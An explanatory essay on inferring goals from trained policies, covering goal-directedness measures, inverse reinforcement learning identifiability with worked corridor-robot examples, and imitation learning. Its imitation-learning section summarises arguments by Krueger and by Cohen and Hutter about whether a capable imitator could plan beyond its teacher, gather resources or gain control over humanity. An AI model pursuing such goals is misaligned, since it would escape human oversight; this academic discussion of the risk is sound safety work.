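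In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy looks more like the best policy for some randomly chosen reward function or like a policy chosen at random, which avoids listing goals one by one. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. That clue could mislead an auditor of a takeover-trained policy. The car that never left its starting point after training with a constant takeover cost would look aimless, though it might have stayed parked to avoid takeovers.

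### Acting differently when actions have different effects

A good fit can be accidental. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it does not meet their definition of an agent, which requires such adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition because it concerns how a system functions and leaves aside whether it has experiences.

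Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, so it chooses right. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will choose left. A mouse that had already fixed its policy could not respond to the change.

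An engineer could run the test on the corridor robot by swapping the motor's wires so that the command "right" moves the robot left. The frozen policy, which no longer learns, would fail because it would still send "right" and roll down the stairs. The training process would pass because, if the engineer repeated it with the wires swapped, the supervisor would drive the robot to the dock using whichever command now worked, and the new policy would learn to send "left".

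The training program, though, responds only to the supervisor's corrections, so it does not itself aim at the dock. Suppose the engineer moves the dock. If the supervisor doesn't notice, she keeps driving the robot to cell 4, and the new policy learns to go there as before. If she does notice, she changes her corrections and the policy changes with them. The supervisor is the part of the process that responds to the dock, so a system that adapts its policy to reach the dock has to include her.

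The case is less clear for a frozen policy that can see. A household robot with a camera might turn towards a dock wherever someone puts it. Whether that counts as adapting its policy depends on whether the modeller treats the dock's position as part of how the world responds to the robot's actions or as one more input to an unchanged policy. MacDermott and colleagues make this criticism using their own version of the mouse example. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent when the causal model is drawn one way, but not when essentially the same model is drawn another way. A policy with a memory could also pass the motor test within a single run, if it detected that its commands were having the wrong effect and compensated.

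### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a system fits the observer's chosen model rather than a property of the system.

Their main argument is that for any goal, there is a more specific one that adds a condition, and behaviour may fit both. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Similarly, the corridor robot might want to dock, to dock by the shortest route, or to dock without a takeover. Putting the robot in new situations can distinguish between some of these goals, but there is no end to the conditions that could be added.

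They also object that the usual models assume a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The objection applies to a training session, where the supervisor and the policy respond to each other, but it has less force when the policy runs alone in an empty corridor.

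Some of their other examples are weaker. They argue that if the grid contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so every mouse counts as pursuing it. But they acknowledge in a footnote that MEG is 0 for any goal the policy cannot affect, and it is natural to read a score of 0 as no evidence of a goal.

Dennett accepts part of the objection. He holds that an observer can discover beliefs and desires only by adopting the intentional stance, but that whether the resulting predictions succeed is an objective matter. In a passage of *True Believers* reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he describes patterns in human affairs that persist despite physical disturbances that "might as well be considered random". Someone who tracked only the physical details would find the success of the predictions miraculous.

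The corridor calculations partly support both sides. One addition to the list of goals raised the probability that the pacing robot was an agent from 2 to 89 percent, so a score means very little without its list. But anyone who uses the same list and the same assumptions will get the same score. If two auditors use different lists and disagree, the goals they attribute will often predict different behaviour in some new situation, and they can test which prediction is right. Where the predictions never differ, Dennett's view gives no reason to think one auditor is right and the other wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

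### Wanting without a reward signal

Some philosophers think a desire requires a particular kind of learning, so successful prediction is not enough to show that one exists. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argues that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it as having come about helps produce a signal that drives learning. He thinks the brain's dopamine system supplies that signal in people. Action and pleasure usually accompany a desire, but he does not define desire by them.

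Whether this rules out wants in a robot whose engineers never wrote a reward function depends on the training rule. HG-DAgger has no reward signal. RLIF's penalty for takeovers is a reward signal in the ordinary sense, although the engineers did not design it to measure the task.

PVP is harder to classify because it has proxy values and no rewards. But in the corridor, its scores equal the values a robot would learn if it received +1 for a move the supervisor demonstrated and −1 for a move she overrode, with the run ending after either. The labels have the same effect as that reward, so a theory that classifies signals by their effects should probably count them as a reward.

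Under Schroeder's theory, the short takeover would leave the robot with a desire to go right from cell 1 but no desire to dock. The theory also requires the system to represent what it desires. The robot observes only which cell it is in, so it might represent going right from cell 1, but it cannot represent pleasing its supervisor or being rescued.

Patrick Butlin makes a related distinction in *Machine learning, functions and goals* (2022), arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained to give the correct output for each input are not. Reinforcement learning takes into account how an output changes later inputs, so the trained system can use those effects over a whole episode. By this standard, PVP belongs with reinforcement learning even though it has no reward, because it scores an action by where it leads. HG-DAgger belongs with the systems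 that are not agents, because it evaluates each action separately.

The two theories differ about a policy whose training has ended. Butlin's distinction still applies, because it depends on how the policy came about. Schroeder's theory requires a signal that can still drive learning, and a frozen policy has none. On his view, a frozen PVP policy would have at most the habits that an earlier desire produced, while a household robot that its operators keep retraining might still have the desire.

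For Dennett, a system's history makes no difference. He says people can treat a chess computer as having beliefs and desires whatever its origin or material. If one corridor robot learned to go right by copying corrections with HG-DAgger, and another learned it from PVP's scores after the long takeover, but both make the same moves in every cell, then anyone taking the intentional stance must attribute the same goals to both. On a reward theory, the second robot may have wanted something during training, while the first never did.

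## Inverse reinforcement learning: a goal as an inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from behaviour, but it expresses a goal as a reward function that the behaviour would maximise well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who only wants to copy an expert can accept any reward that helps the copying, even if the expert never cared about it. Someone who wants to know what the expert wanted needs the right reward, which is much harder to infer.

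### The supervisor's reward and the policy's reward

An auditor can infer a reward that explains the supervisor's takeovers or one that explains the trained policy's behaviour. The two rewards can differ because the policy's behaviour depends on the training rule as well as the takeovers.

In the corridor, the supervisor who used the short takeover wanted the robot docked. PVP turned her takeover into a policy that paces between cells 1 and 2. A reward for docking, or for staying off the stairs, might explain her behaviour, but explaining the robot's behaviour requires a reward that makes pacing worthwhile, such as one for each move right from cell 1. An auditor who inferred the docking reward from the takeovers and reported it as the robot's goal would therefore be wrong.

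An engineer also has less evidence about the supervisor than about the robot. The engineer can put the robot in every cell a thousand times and count what it does, but the supervisor provides only a handful of takeovers, and nobody can return her to the same state of mind to repeat them.

### How many rewards fit one policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives the condition a reward must meet to explain a policy that makes no mistakes. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as large a long-run sum of rewards as any other action. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that are non-zero in only a few states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For a robot that always goes right, this favours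 a reward only at the dock, but the preference for simple rewards is the interpreter's, not the robot's.

Policies that sometimes choose worse actions reveal more, because the frequency of each action carries information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices. If V(s) is the long-run sum it expects from state s, entropy bonus included, its best policy is

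π(a|s) = exp( [r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / α )

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer can measure π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function, as long as π gives every action a nonzero probability. Each choice of V gives a different reward for which π is the best policy, and no other rewards fit.

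The policy does not determine all the rewards because three cells with three moves each have nine rewards, but only six independent probabilities. Each cell contributes two, since its three probabilities add up to 1. Three numbers remain free, one value of V for each cell, and more data would not determine them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this is a property of the model, not a weakness of any particular method, and traces the result to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar published a version in 2002.

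### Three rewards for one corridor robot

Suppose a corridor robot goes right with probability 0.9 in every cell, and stays or goes left with probability 0.05 each. Let α be 1 and γ be 0.9. The scores below for cells 2 and 3 are calculated from the formula, with V at the dock set to 0 because the run ends there.

| Reward | V in cells 1, 2 and 3 | Going right | Staying | Going left | Extra for reaching the dock |
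|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 0, 0, 0 | −0.11 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Small prize | 1.01, 1.005, 1 | 0 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0.9 |
| Large prize | 8.1, 9, 10 | −0.11 | −2.0 to −2.1 | −1.1 to −1.3 | 10 |

All three rewards produce exactly the same policy. The no-prize reward is the logarithm of the robot's action probabilities. Pronovost and colleagues showed that every policy has a reward of this form. Here it describes a robot that strongly dislikes every move except right, while the other two seem to describe a robot that wants to dock.

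Now the engineer moves the dock to cell 1 and builds a wall where it used to stand, so that going right from cell 3 leaves the robot in cell 3. We assume that the prize moves with the dock and the other scores stay the same. A robot in cell 2 that can recompute its best policy would move left, to the new dock, 84 percent of the time under the large-prize reward and 5 percent of the time under the no-prize reward.

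The small-prize reward also predicts 5 percent, because a prize of 0.9 is too small to offset the penalty of 2.9 that still applies to going left. In the original corridor, the prize mainly replaced the entropy bonus the robot gave up when the run ended. So even if the inferred reward includes a prize for docking, the robot may ignore the dock once it is moved.

The formula only assigns a high score to going right from cell 3. The interpreter also chose to treat this score as a prize for the dock rather than for the far end of the corridor. If the prize belonged to the far end, the robot would keep pushing against the wall.

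### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the corridor never changes, training a new robot on any of the three rewards, with the same entropy bonus, gives the same behaviour. The rewards also agree about policies the robot does not follow. Each ranks going straight to the dock above pacing by the same margin. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment only if they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive constant, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, and redistributing reward among the states an action might lead to while keeping the average the same. The second, known as potential shaping, is what changing V does in the corridor.

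*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses such results to work out which sources of evidence are enough for which uses. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the question the user cares about. Noisy behaviour like the corridor robot's is enough to compute the best policy in the same environment. Perfect behaviour is less informative, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

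The ambiguity matters much more when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on where an action leads. In the corridor, going right from cell 2 never leads to cell 1, so the reward for that outcome could be −100 or +100 without affecting anything the robot has done. If someone swaps the motor's wires, that outcome becomes routine and its reward matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions change, the inferred reward can be essentially anything. A result this strong requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, but the corridor shows that transfer can fail even when rewards don't.

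An auditor wants to know a policy's goal mostly so that she can predict what it will do in situations where she can't yet watch it, but IRL is reliable only for situations where she already can. Cao and colleagues make the same point using Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting models. People's habits under one set of rules are a poor guide to what they will do when the rules change, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind the habits.

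### Reading a takeover as a choice

On the supervisor's side, the behaviour to explain includes stopping the robot, steering it and leaving it alone. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, most of which nobody ever spells out. The probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

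Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c leads to, r is the total reward the person assigns to that behaviour, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward from an observed choice.

With an emergency stop, a person can press the button, which keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the run, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. A corridor supervisor who presses the button as the robot turns left from cell 1 shows that she prefers a robot stranded in cell 1 to one on the stairs, but her choice gives no information about the dock. When a person pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes she could have given, each of which smoothly bends the arm's planned path. Jeon and colleagues add that her choice of method is also informative. If she could have steered the robot but switched it off, switching it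 off was presumably the better response to what she saw.

The inference depends on what the interpreter thinks her options led to. Suppose that the corridor supervisor has one of two aims, equally likely at the start. Either she wants the robot docked or she only wants it off the stairs. Achieving her aim is worth 1, and β is 3. As the robot turns left from cell 1, she can do nothing, use the short takeover or use the long one. In this constructed example, the probability that she wants the robot docked becomes:

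| What she does | If she expects the robot to stay where she leaves it | If she expects it to finish the trip alone |
|---|---|---|
| short takeover | 8% | 50% |
| long takeover | 65% | 50% |

In the corridor example, the supervisor did want the robot docked, and she may have let go early because she trusted it to manage the rest. If so, an interpreter who assumes the robot would have stayed put is 92 percent confident of the wrong aim. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk when options are implicit. Korkmaz and Bıyık address part of it by learning what the supervisor expects the robot to do.

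Takeovers have one advantage over plain demonstrations as evidence because they compare pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between arbitrary pieces of behaviour would determine a reward almost completely. Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones if people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, because the rate of mistakes then shows how far apart the values are. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an exactly correct model of the mistakes, neither of which a training session provides.

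### If the supervisor is assumed to be optimal

As β grows, the formula turns into a strict requirement that whatever she chose was at least as good as every alternative. A single lapse can then rule out her real aim. In the example session, she let the robot go left from cell 2 on the first step. If docking sooner is better than docking later, a perfect supervisor who wanted the robot docked would have taken over at once. Because she didn't, the docking reward is permanently ruled out, while the zero reward remains possible, as it does whatever she chooses.

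With a moderate β, her silence only makes the docking reward less probable, and later evidence can restore it. This assumption suits real supervisors better, because they sometimes react late or make mistakes. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows mathematically that a method that assumes noisy choices, with better actions exponentially more likely, can still rank all policies correctly if it has the amount of noise wrong, while one that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. If the noisy-choice method only has to find the best policies, the person only needs to take the best action more often than any other.

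Real supervisors break that last condition when their mistakes are habitual, because habits don't average out the way random slips do. A supervisor who always waits a second too long lets the car drift every time, so drifting becomes her most frequent choice in those states. A noisy-choice method then infers that she doesn't mind the drift. Because the error is in the model of the supervisor, more takeovers of the same kind strengthen the wrong inference.

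### Small errors in the assumptions

IRL methods also assume a discount factor and a description of how actions change the world. A small error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose the corridor robot discounts at 0.9 and the auditor assumes 0.89. She may choose any V, so suppose she sets it to 1,000 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Her reward explains the policy perfectly under her assumption. But the terms in V cancel in the long run only if the discount factor is right. With the true factor of 0.9, they leave an extra reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in cell 1. A new robot trained on this reward, with γ at 0.9, would settle in cell 1, next to the stairs.

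Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is a general problem. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. Any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward at least about 0.5 away from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to very different rewards.

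These are worst cases. Few auditors would pick a value of 1,000 for one cell, and a method restricted to modest or sparse rewards may avoid the worst of them if the true reward is also modest or sparse. Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. The theorems show that a nearly right model is not guaranteed to give a nearly right reward, though it may still do so.

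The problem is less severe for a policy trained with RLIF or PVP than for its supervisor, because the training code specifies the policy's discount factor, while nobody knows how a driver weighs a bump now against a delay later. It is still unclear how close training came to the best policy for that discount factor. HG-DAgger has no discount factor, so an auditor who applies IRL to one of its policies has to invent one.

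### Why simplicity does not settle it

An obvious way out is to infer the agent's shortcomings along with its reward and prefer the simplest explanation overall. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. A planner may be rational, lazy or perverse. Any reward at all can explain any policy if the planner is chosen to suit it. For the robot that always goes right, the explanations include:

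- it wants to dock, and it plans well;
- it wants to avoid docking, and it always picks the worst plan for what it wants;
- it wants nothing, and its planner outputs "go right" whatever the reward;
- it gets a reward for each move that it in fact makes, and it looks only one step ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that the policy wants to reach the dock is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to avoid the dock but chooses the worst actions for doing so. Explanations that consist of little more than the policy itself are close to the simplest possible. For human behaviour, the explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which mistakes people make and how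 large they are, and human judgements about this vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about human behaviour as a conjecture with qualitative support, while their claims about the rival explanations follow from their definitions and a reasonable choice of programming language.

Watching the agent in other environments does not help either, because a perverse planner with a reversed reward makes the same choices in every environment as a sensible planner with the sensible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what is reasonable that observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many of these beliefs, since they often agree about what others want.

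An engineer studying a trained policy can look at the design of the system as well as the policy's behaviour, and IRL makes no use of this evidence. RLIF's program adjusts the policy to increase a score, which is a good reason to dismiss the planner that seeks the worst outcome. For HG-DAgger, the same kind of evidence points towards the explanations that seem degenerate. Its program made certain actions more probable in certain states without comparing their consequences, and "a reward for each move that it in fact makes" is a fair summary of that.

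### Watching the agent in several environments

If the interpreter can trust the agent to plan well, varying the environment narrows the set of possible rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in their units, as prices in dollars differ from prices in cents, or by a constant added everywhere. These lead to the same behaviour in every environment, and Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity harmless. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another.

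Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, leaving as candidates those consistent with all the observed policies. If the experimenter can freely set the effects of the agent's actions, a small number of environments, growing only with the logarithm of the problem's size, is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. If the choice of environments is limited, picking the most informative one at each stage does nearly as well as the best possible plan. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, so Amin and Singh assume that the agent wants something.

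Cao and colleagues obtain a similar result with only two observations. If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together fix the reward up to a constant. Each agent has its own value function, so a corridor with three cells has six unknown values. Comparing the policies gives nine equations, one for each cell and move. With more equations than unknowns, there may also be no solution. In that case, no single reward explains both policies, and the auditor learns that the assumption of a fixed goal was wrong.

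The choice of environments matters as much as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same kinds of square in different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but teaching only in the other leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures. Similarly, a hundred takeovers on the same straight road may reveal less about a driver's aims than a few at different junctions.

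### A goal or a redescription

The formula gives a reward for every policy with some randomness, so finding a reward is not evidence of a goal. The reward is informative only if it could have failed to fit.

Neither the large-prize reward nor the small-prize reward correctly predicts how a finished corridor policy behaves when it is tested in a second environment. Suppose the engineer disconnects the motor, so every command leaves the robot in its cell, and suppose rewards depend only on the cell and the command. All commands now have the same consequences, so a planning agent would choose by their immediate rewards. In cell 2, the large-prize reward predicts that the robot will send "left" 21 percent of the time, up from 5 percent with the motor connected. In cell 3, the small-prize reward predicts "right" 96 percent of the time, up from 90 percent. But a frozen policy that observes only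 its cell cannot detect that the motor is disconnected, so its choices stay the same.

The no-prize reward is the only member of the family that passes. The policy stays unchanged only if V is the same in neighbouring cells, and since V is 0 at the dock, it must be 0 everywhere. The reward is then the logarithm of the robot's own action probabilities. So for this robot, IRL with ideal data in two environments returns the policy itself, written as a reward.

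An interpreter could still say that the robot's goal is to dock. She could let rewards depend on the landing state and add a suitable score for sending "right" and not moving. She could also assume that the robot wants to dock but wrongly believes its motor works, a natural assumption since the robot can't check. Standard IRL doesn't allow this second explanation, because it assumes that the agent knows how its actions work. The failed test is therefore evidence against the claim that the robot wants to dock and adapts to its situation, but the robot may still want to dock and be mistaken about its motor.

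*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a discussion of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, points out that if two physical theories will never disagree about any observation, it makes no practical difference which one people use. The choice between two rewards that predict the same behaviour can make a difference, because engineers may train a more capable robot on the one they choose. A successor trained to dock would look for a way round an obstacle, whereas one trained on the old robot's action probabilities would go on sending "right" 90 percent of the time.

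An inferred reward can do more than redescribe a policy's behavior if the interpreter restricts its form in advance. Suppose a household robot with a camera heads for its dock wherever someone puts the dock. A reward built from the robot's action probabilities needs a separate score for every action in every image. A reward of 1 for docking and 0 for everything else is far shorter, and an auditor who has seen the dock in ten places can use it to predict the robot's path in an eleventh. If the predictions hold, the reward has captured something that a list of past actions would miss. Goal-directedness scores such as MEG are also based on this kind of predictive success. The auditor has to choose the short reward before she sees the new path, because with enough freedom she could always adjust the reward to fit afterwards.

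Even a short reward that predicts the policy's actions well may not be the policy's own goal. If the supervisor always steered towards the dock and the policy copies her accurately, IRL will infer the same docking reward from both. That reward explains why she steered as she did, but it fits the policy because the policy imitates her.

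## Mimicry: acting as the supervisor would, with no further goal

Under the mimicry account, the same reasoning applies to every policy trained by copying. Such training does not require the policy to want what its supervisor wants.

The best argument for the account comes from the loss in behavioural cloning and HG-DAgger. With enough data, the loss in a state s approaches

average of −log π(a|s) = entropy of h + KL(h, π)

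Training cannot change the entropy of the supervisor's choices, so it can reduce only the KL term, which reaches zero when π equals h, her action probabilities. The best possible policy therefore predicts those probabilities exactly, given what the machine observes, and the formula has no term for the consequences of her actions.

A policy can even do the task better than she does and have a higher loss. Suppose she goes right from cell 2 of the corridor 90 percent of the time and stays put 10 percent. A policy with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.33, while one that goes right 99.9 percent of the time docks sooner but has a loss of 0.69.

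In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a "copycat" and says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Greater ability should only make a copycat match the human's behaviour more closely, whereas it makes a planner better at reaching its goal. Christiano also answers two common objections. The first is that a person may know things the machine's sensors miss, but the copycat can still predict her action from what the sensors show. The second is that she may be too clumsy to do the task by hand, but the copycat can then imitate her working with the help of another AI system.

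### Three things a mimic may have learned

A policy can match the supervisor on every recorded state and still produce its actions in any of these ways:

- **A reaction copier** has learned a map from situations to movements, such as "go right in cell 2".
- **A decision copier** has learned the supervisor's way of choosing, including her goals, habits and mistakes.
- **A goal copier** has learned what she was trying to achieve but pursues it in its own way.

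Suppose the corridor robot has a camera that shows the dock, and the supervisor has always driven it right, to the dock in cell 4. In this constructed example, the engineer then moves the dock:

| Where the dock is | Reaction copier | Decision copier | Goal copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 4, as in training | right | right | right |
| cell 1 | right | left | left |
| a side room, with a long way in through a door and a short way through a gap the supervisor thinks too narrow | right | through the door | through the gap |

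The training loss is the same for all three, so it doesn't determine which one the robot becomes. That depends on the network, the variety of the data and what the robot can observe. A robot that observes only its cell number has to be a reaction copier. A robot that has seen its supervisor drive to docks in twenty different rooms could more easily have learned something about docks.

Only the decision copier acts as the supervisor would in every row, but it is also the hardest to describe as having no goal. To predict that she would turn left, it has to use the fact that she wants the robot docked. A defender of the mimicry account can reply that her goal is in the policy only as part of what it predicts, as a storm is in a weather model. The difficulty with this reply is that the robot, unlike a weather model, carries out its predictions.

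### Whether an imitator inherits its teacher's goal

Suppose the supervisor trains the robot while she wants it docked, then decides that it should wait in cell 2 because other robots need the dock. If the robot switches to waiting in cell 2, it seems never to have had docking as its goal and to have only been following whatever goal she had. If it keeps docking, docking seems to have become its own goal.

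As when the engineer moves the dock, the answer depends on whether we count training as part of the robot. A frozen policy keeps docking, while one that the engineers keep retraining on the supervisor's corrections will follow her to cell 2. The exception is a frozen decision copier that has learned how she weighs one robot's needs against another's. It could see the queue at the dock and change course without retraining, and it would then be about as goal-directed as she is.

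The best argument that imitators inherit goals concerns new situations. A supervisor who plans will act differently as circumstances change, so a list of her past movements won't predict what she does in new ones. It is hard to see how a policy could keep matching her there without doing some of the same planning. But such a policy might plan only as she would. It would then have no reason to protect itself or gather resources beyond what she would do in its place, and it could ask her when it was unsure. The cloned policies that engineers train today extrapolate instead of asking, and the resulting behaviour may resemble neither hers nor any sensible plan.

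Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that the extrapolation could be dangerous. A flexible network biased toward simple explanations should learn to approximate the planning behind a person's decisions, but probably won't match it exactly. If the person plans only a few steps ahead, the network may learn to plan without that limit and pursue the person's goal much further than the person would. Krueger is very unsure how much this matters. The errors may be harmless, or engineers could choose networks that are unlikely to plan.

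Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five other arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They mainly argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. They answer Krueger's argument by pointing out that a predictor has to fit all its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that the predictor needs to simulate only ordinary human planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality".

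Their reply is more convincing for an imitator trained on a wide range of human behaviour than for one trained on takeovers. They accept that it would not apply to a dataset in which every action was optimal, though they doubt that anyone could build one. In a small world, such a dataset can arise by accident. The corridor supervisor moved right three times, as a perfect planner would, so training on that record cannot favour the human way of choosing over the planner's. For a small network that only steers, a simple set of reactions is probably more likely than either kind of planning, so the dispute matters more for robots built on large pretrained models.

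### When the machine cannot match the person

Christiano ultimately rejects simple mimicry for a different reason. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks the pile over 5 percent of the time. The robot can knock the blocks over just as she does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. Because she sometimes knocks the blocks over but never stacks them that slowly, the robot's best imitation of her, by several natural measures including KL(robot, human), is to fail every time.

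Takeovers avoid much of this problem because the supervisor works through the robot's own controls, so every correction is a movement the robot can make. HG-DAgger also compares single actions rather than whole attempts, so it would not lead directly to constant failure. But the mismatch can return when the supervisor reacts to something the robot's sensors miss.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person should make herself easy to imitate. She always completes the task but tries to look like the machine, while the machine is trained to look like her and a second program is trained to tell them apart. With the blocks, she would learn to stack slowly. The method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. If she can only walk and the machine can only crawl, it cannot learn to move by imitating her. Christiano values the scheme because only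 the person chooses actions for their effects on the world, while the programs are trained only to imitate her or to detect the imitation.

A takeover supervisor could do something similar by correcting the robot in ways it can reproduce, given its sensors and reaction time. She would need to know what the robot can perceive.

### Copying a rescuer

HG-DAgger learns about the supervisor mostly from moments when something has gone wrong. This affects which states the record of her actions covers. When the policy's inputs leave out something she was reacting to, the record also misrepresents how she acts.

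Suppose that cars approach a crossing and their sensors cannot see a bush where pedestrians sometimes appear. In this constructed example, a driver would brake on 10 percent of approaches, when someone steps out. The policy doesn't brake, so she always takes over on those occasions. She also takes over on 5 percent of the other approaches, to steer. The share of takeovers in which she brakes is then

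0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

A policy that copies these takeovers perfectly will brake on 69 percent of approaches, seven times as often as she would. It correctly predicts what she does when she takes over, but the engineers wanted to know how she drives.

HACO's cars may be a real case. Li and colleagues attribute the cars' slow driving and frequent yielding to supervisors who rescued them by slowing down. But the cars were slow compared with cars trained by reinforcement learning, and people may drive more cautiously than those cars anyway. On the simulator's score, which rewards progress, speed and arrival, the human driver averaged 358 in ordinary driving, HACO's cars 349, and the best car trained on the score 387. HACO's cars also finished fewer drives than the human, which lowers their score, so there is little sign that they drove more slowly than she normally did. A better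 test would have some supervisors rescue the car by braking and others by steering, then compare how fast the trained cars drive on an empty road.

Even if the cars copied her caution, they were less safe, with 0.79 collisions per drive compared with 0.16 for the human.

Examples of rescues are still valuable, because they show how to recover from the machine's own mistakes. In the same tests, cloning from an hour of the human's ordinary driving succeeded 1 percent of the time, and HG-DAgger succeeded 4 percent of the time. Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives extra weight to the steps from takeovers, reached 64 percent. The two takeover methods had only one run each, but the gap between them is large. Removing the rescues to make the policy's driving more typical would probably make it worse.

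### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can also predict the supervisor's actions from something she was not responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It then has a low training loss but drives badly, while the same network with the dashboard hidden learns to respond to pedestrians.

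The mistake can go unnoticed because the wrong rule fits almost all of the recorded data. Suppose a recorded drive has 100 steps, and the driver brakes for ten steps in a row because of a pedestrian. The light shows whether she braked on the step before. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first braking step, when the light is still off, and on the first step after she stops braking, when it is still on. It is right on the other 98. But if the policy follows this rule when driving alone and starts with the light off, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking.

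de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team's simulated driving test that fit this pattern. One policy saw only the current overhead image, and another also saw where the car had recently been:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
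| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the human's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks and video games. Some of the resulting policies needed far more demonstrations, and others never learned the task.

Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert responds to. The program can ask the expert what she would do in states where policies using different subsets disagree most, or it can run those policies and compare their rewards. Asking the expert this way required far fewer answers than DAgger.

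Takeovers provide some of this evidence, but less than DAgger does. Under DAgger, the confused car keeps control as it approaches the pedestrian. The light stays off while the expert labels each step "brake", so every label contradicts the false rule. In a takeover, the supervisor's braking prevents the accident but also turns the light on after one step, so only the first step of her correction contradicts the false rule.

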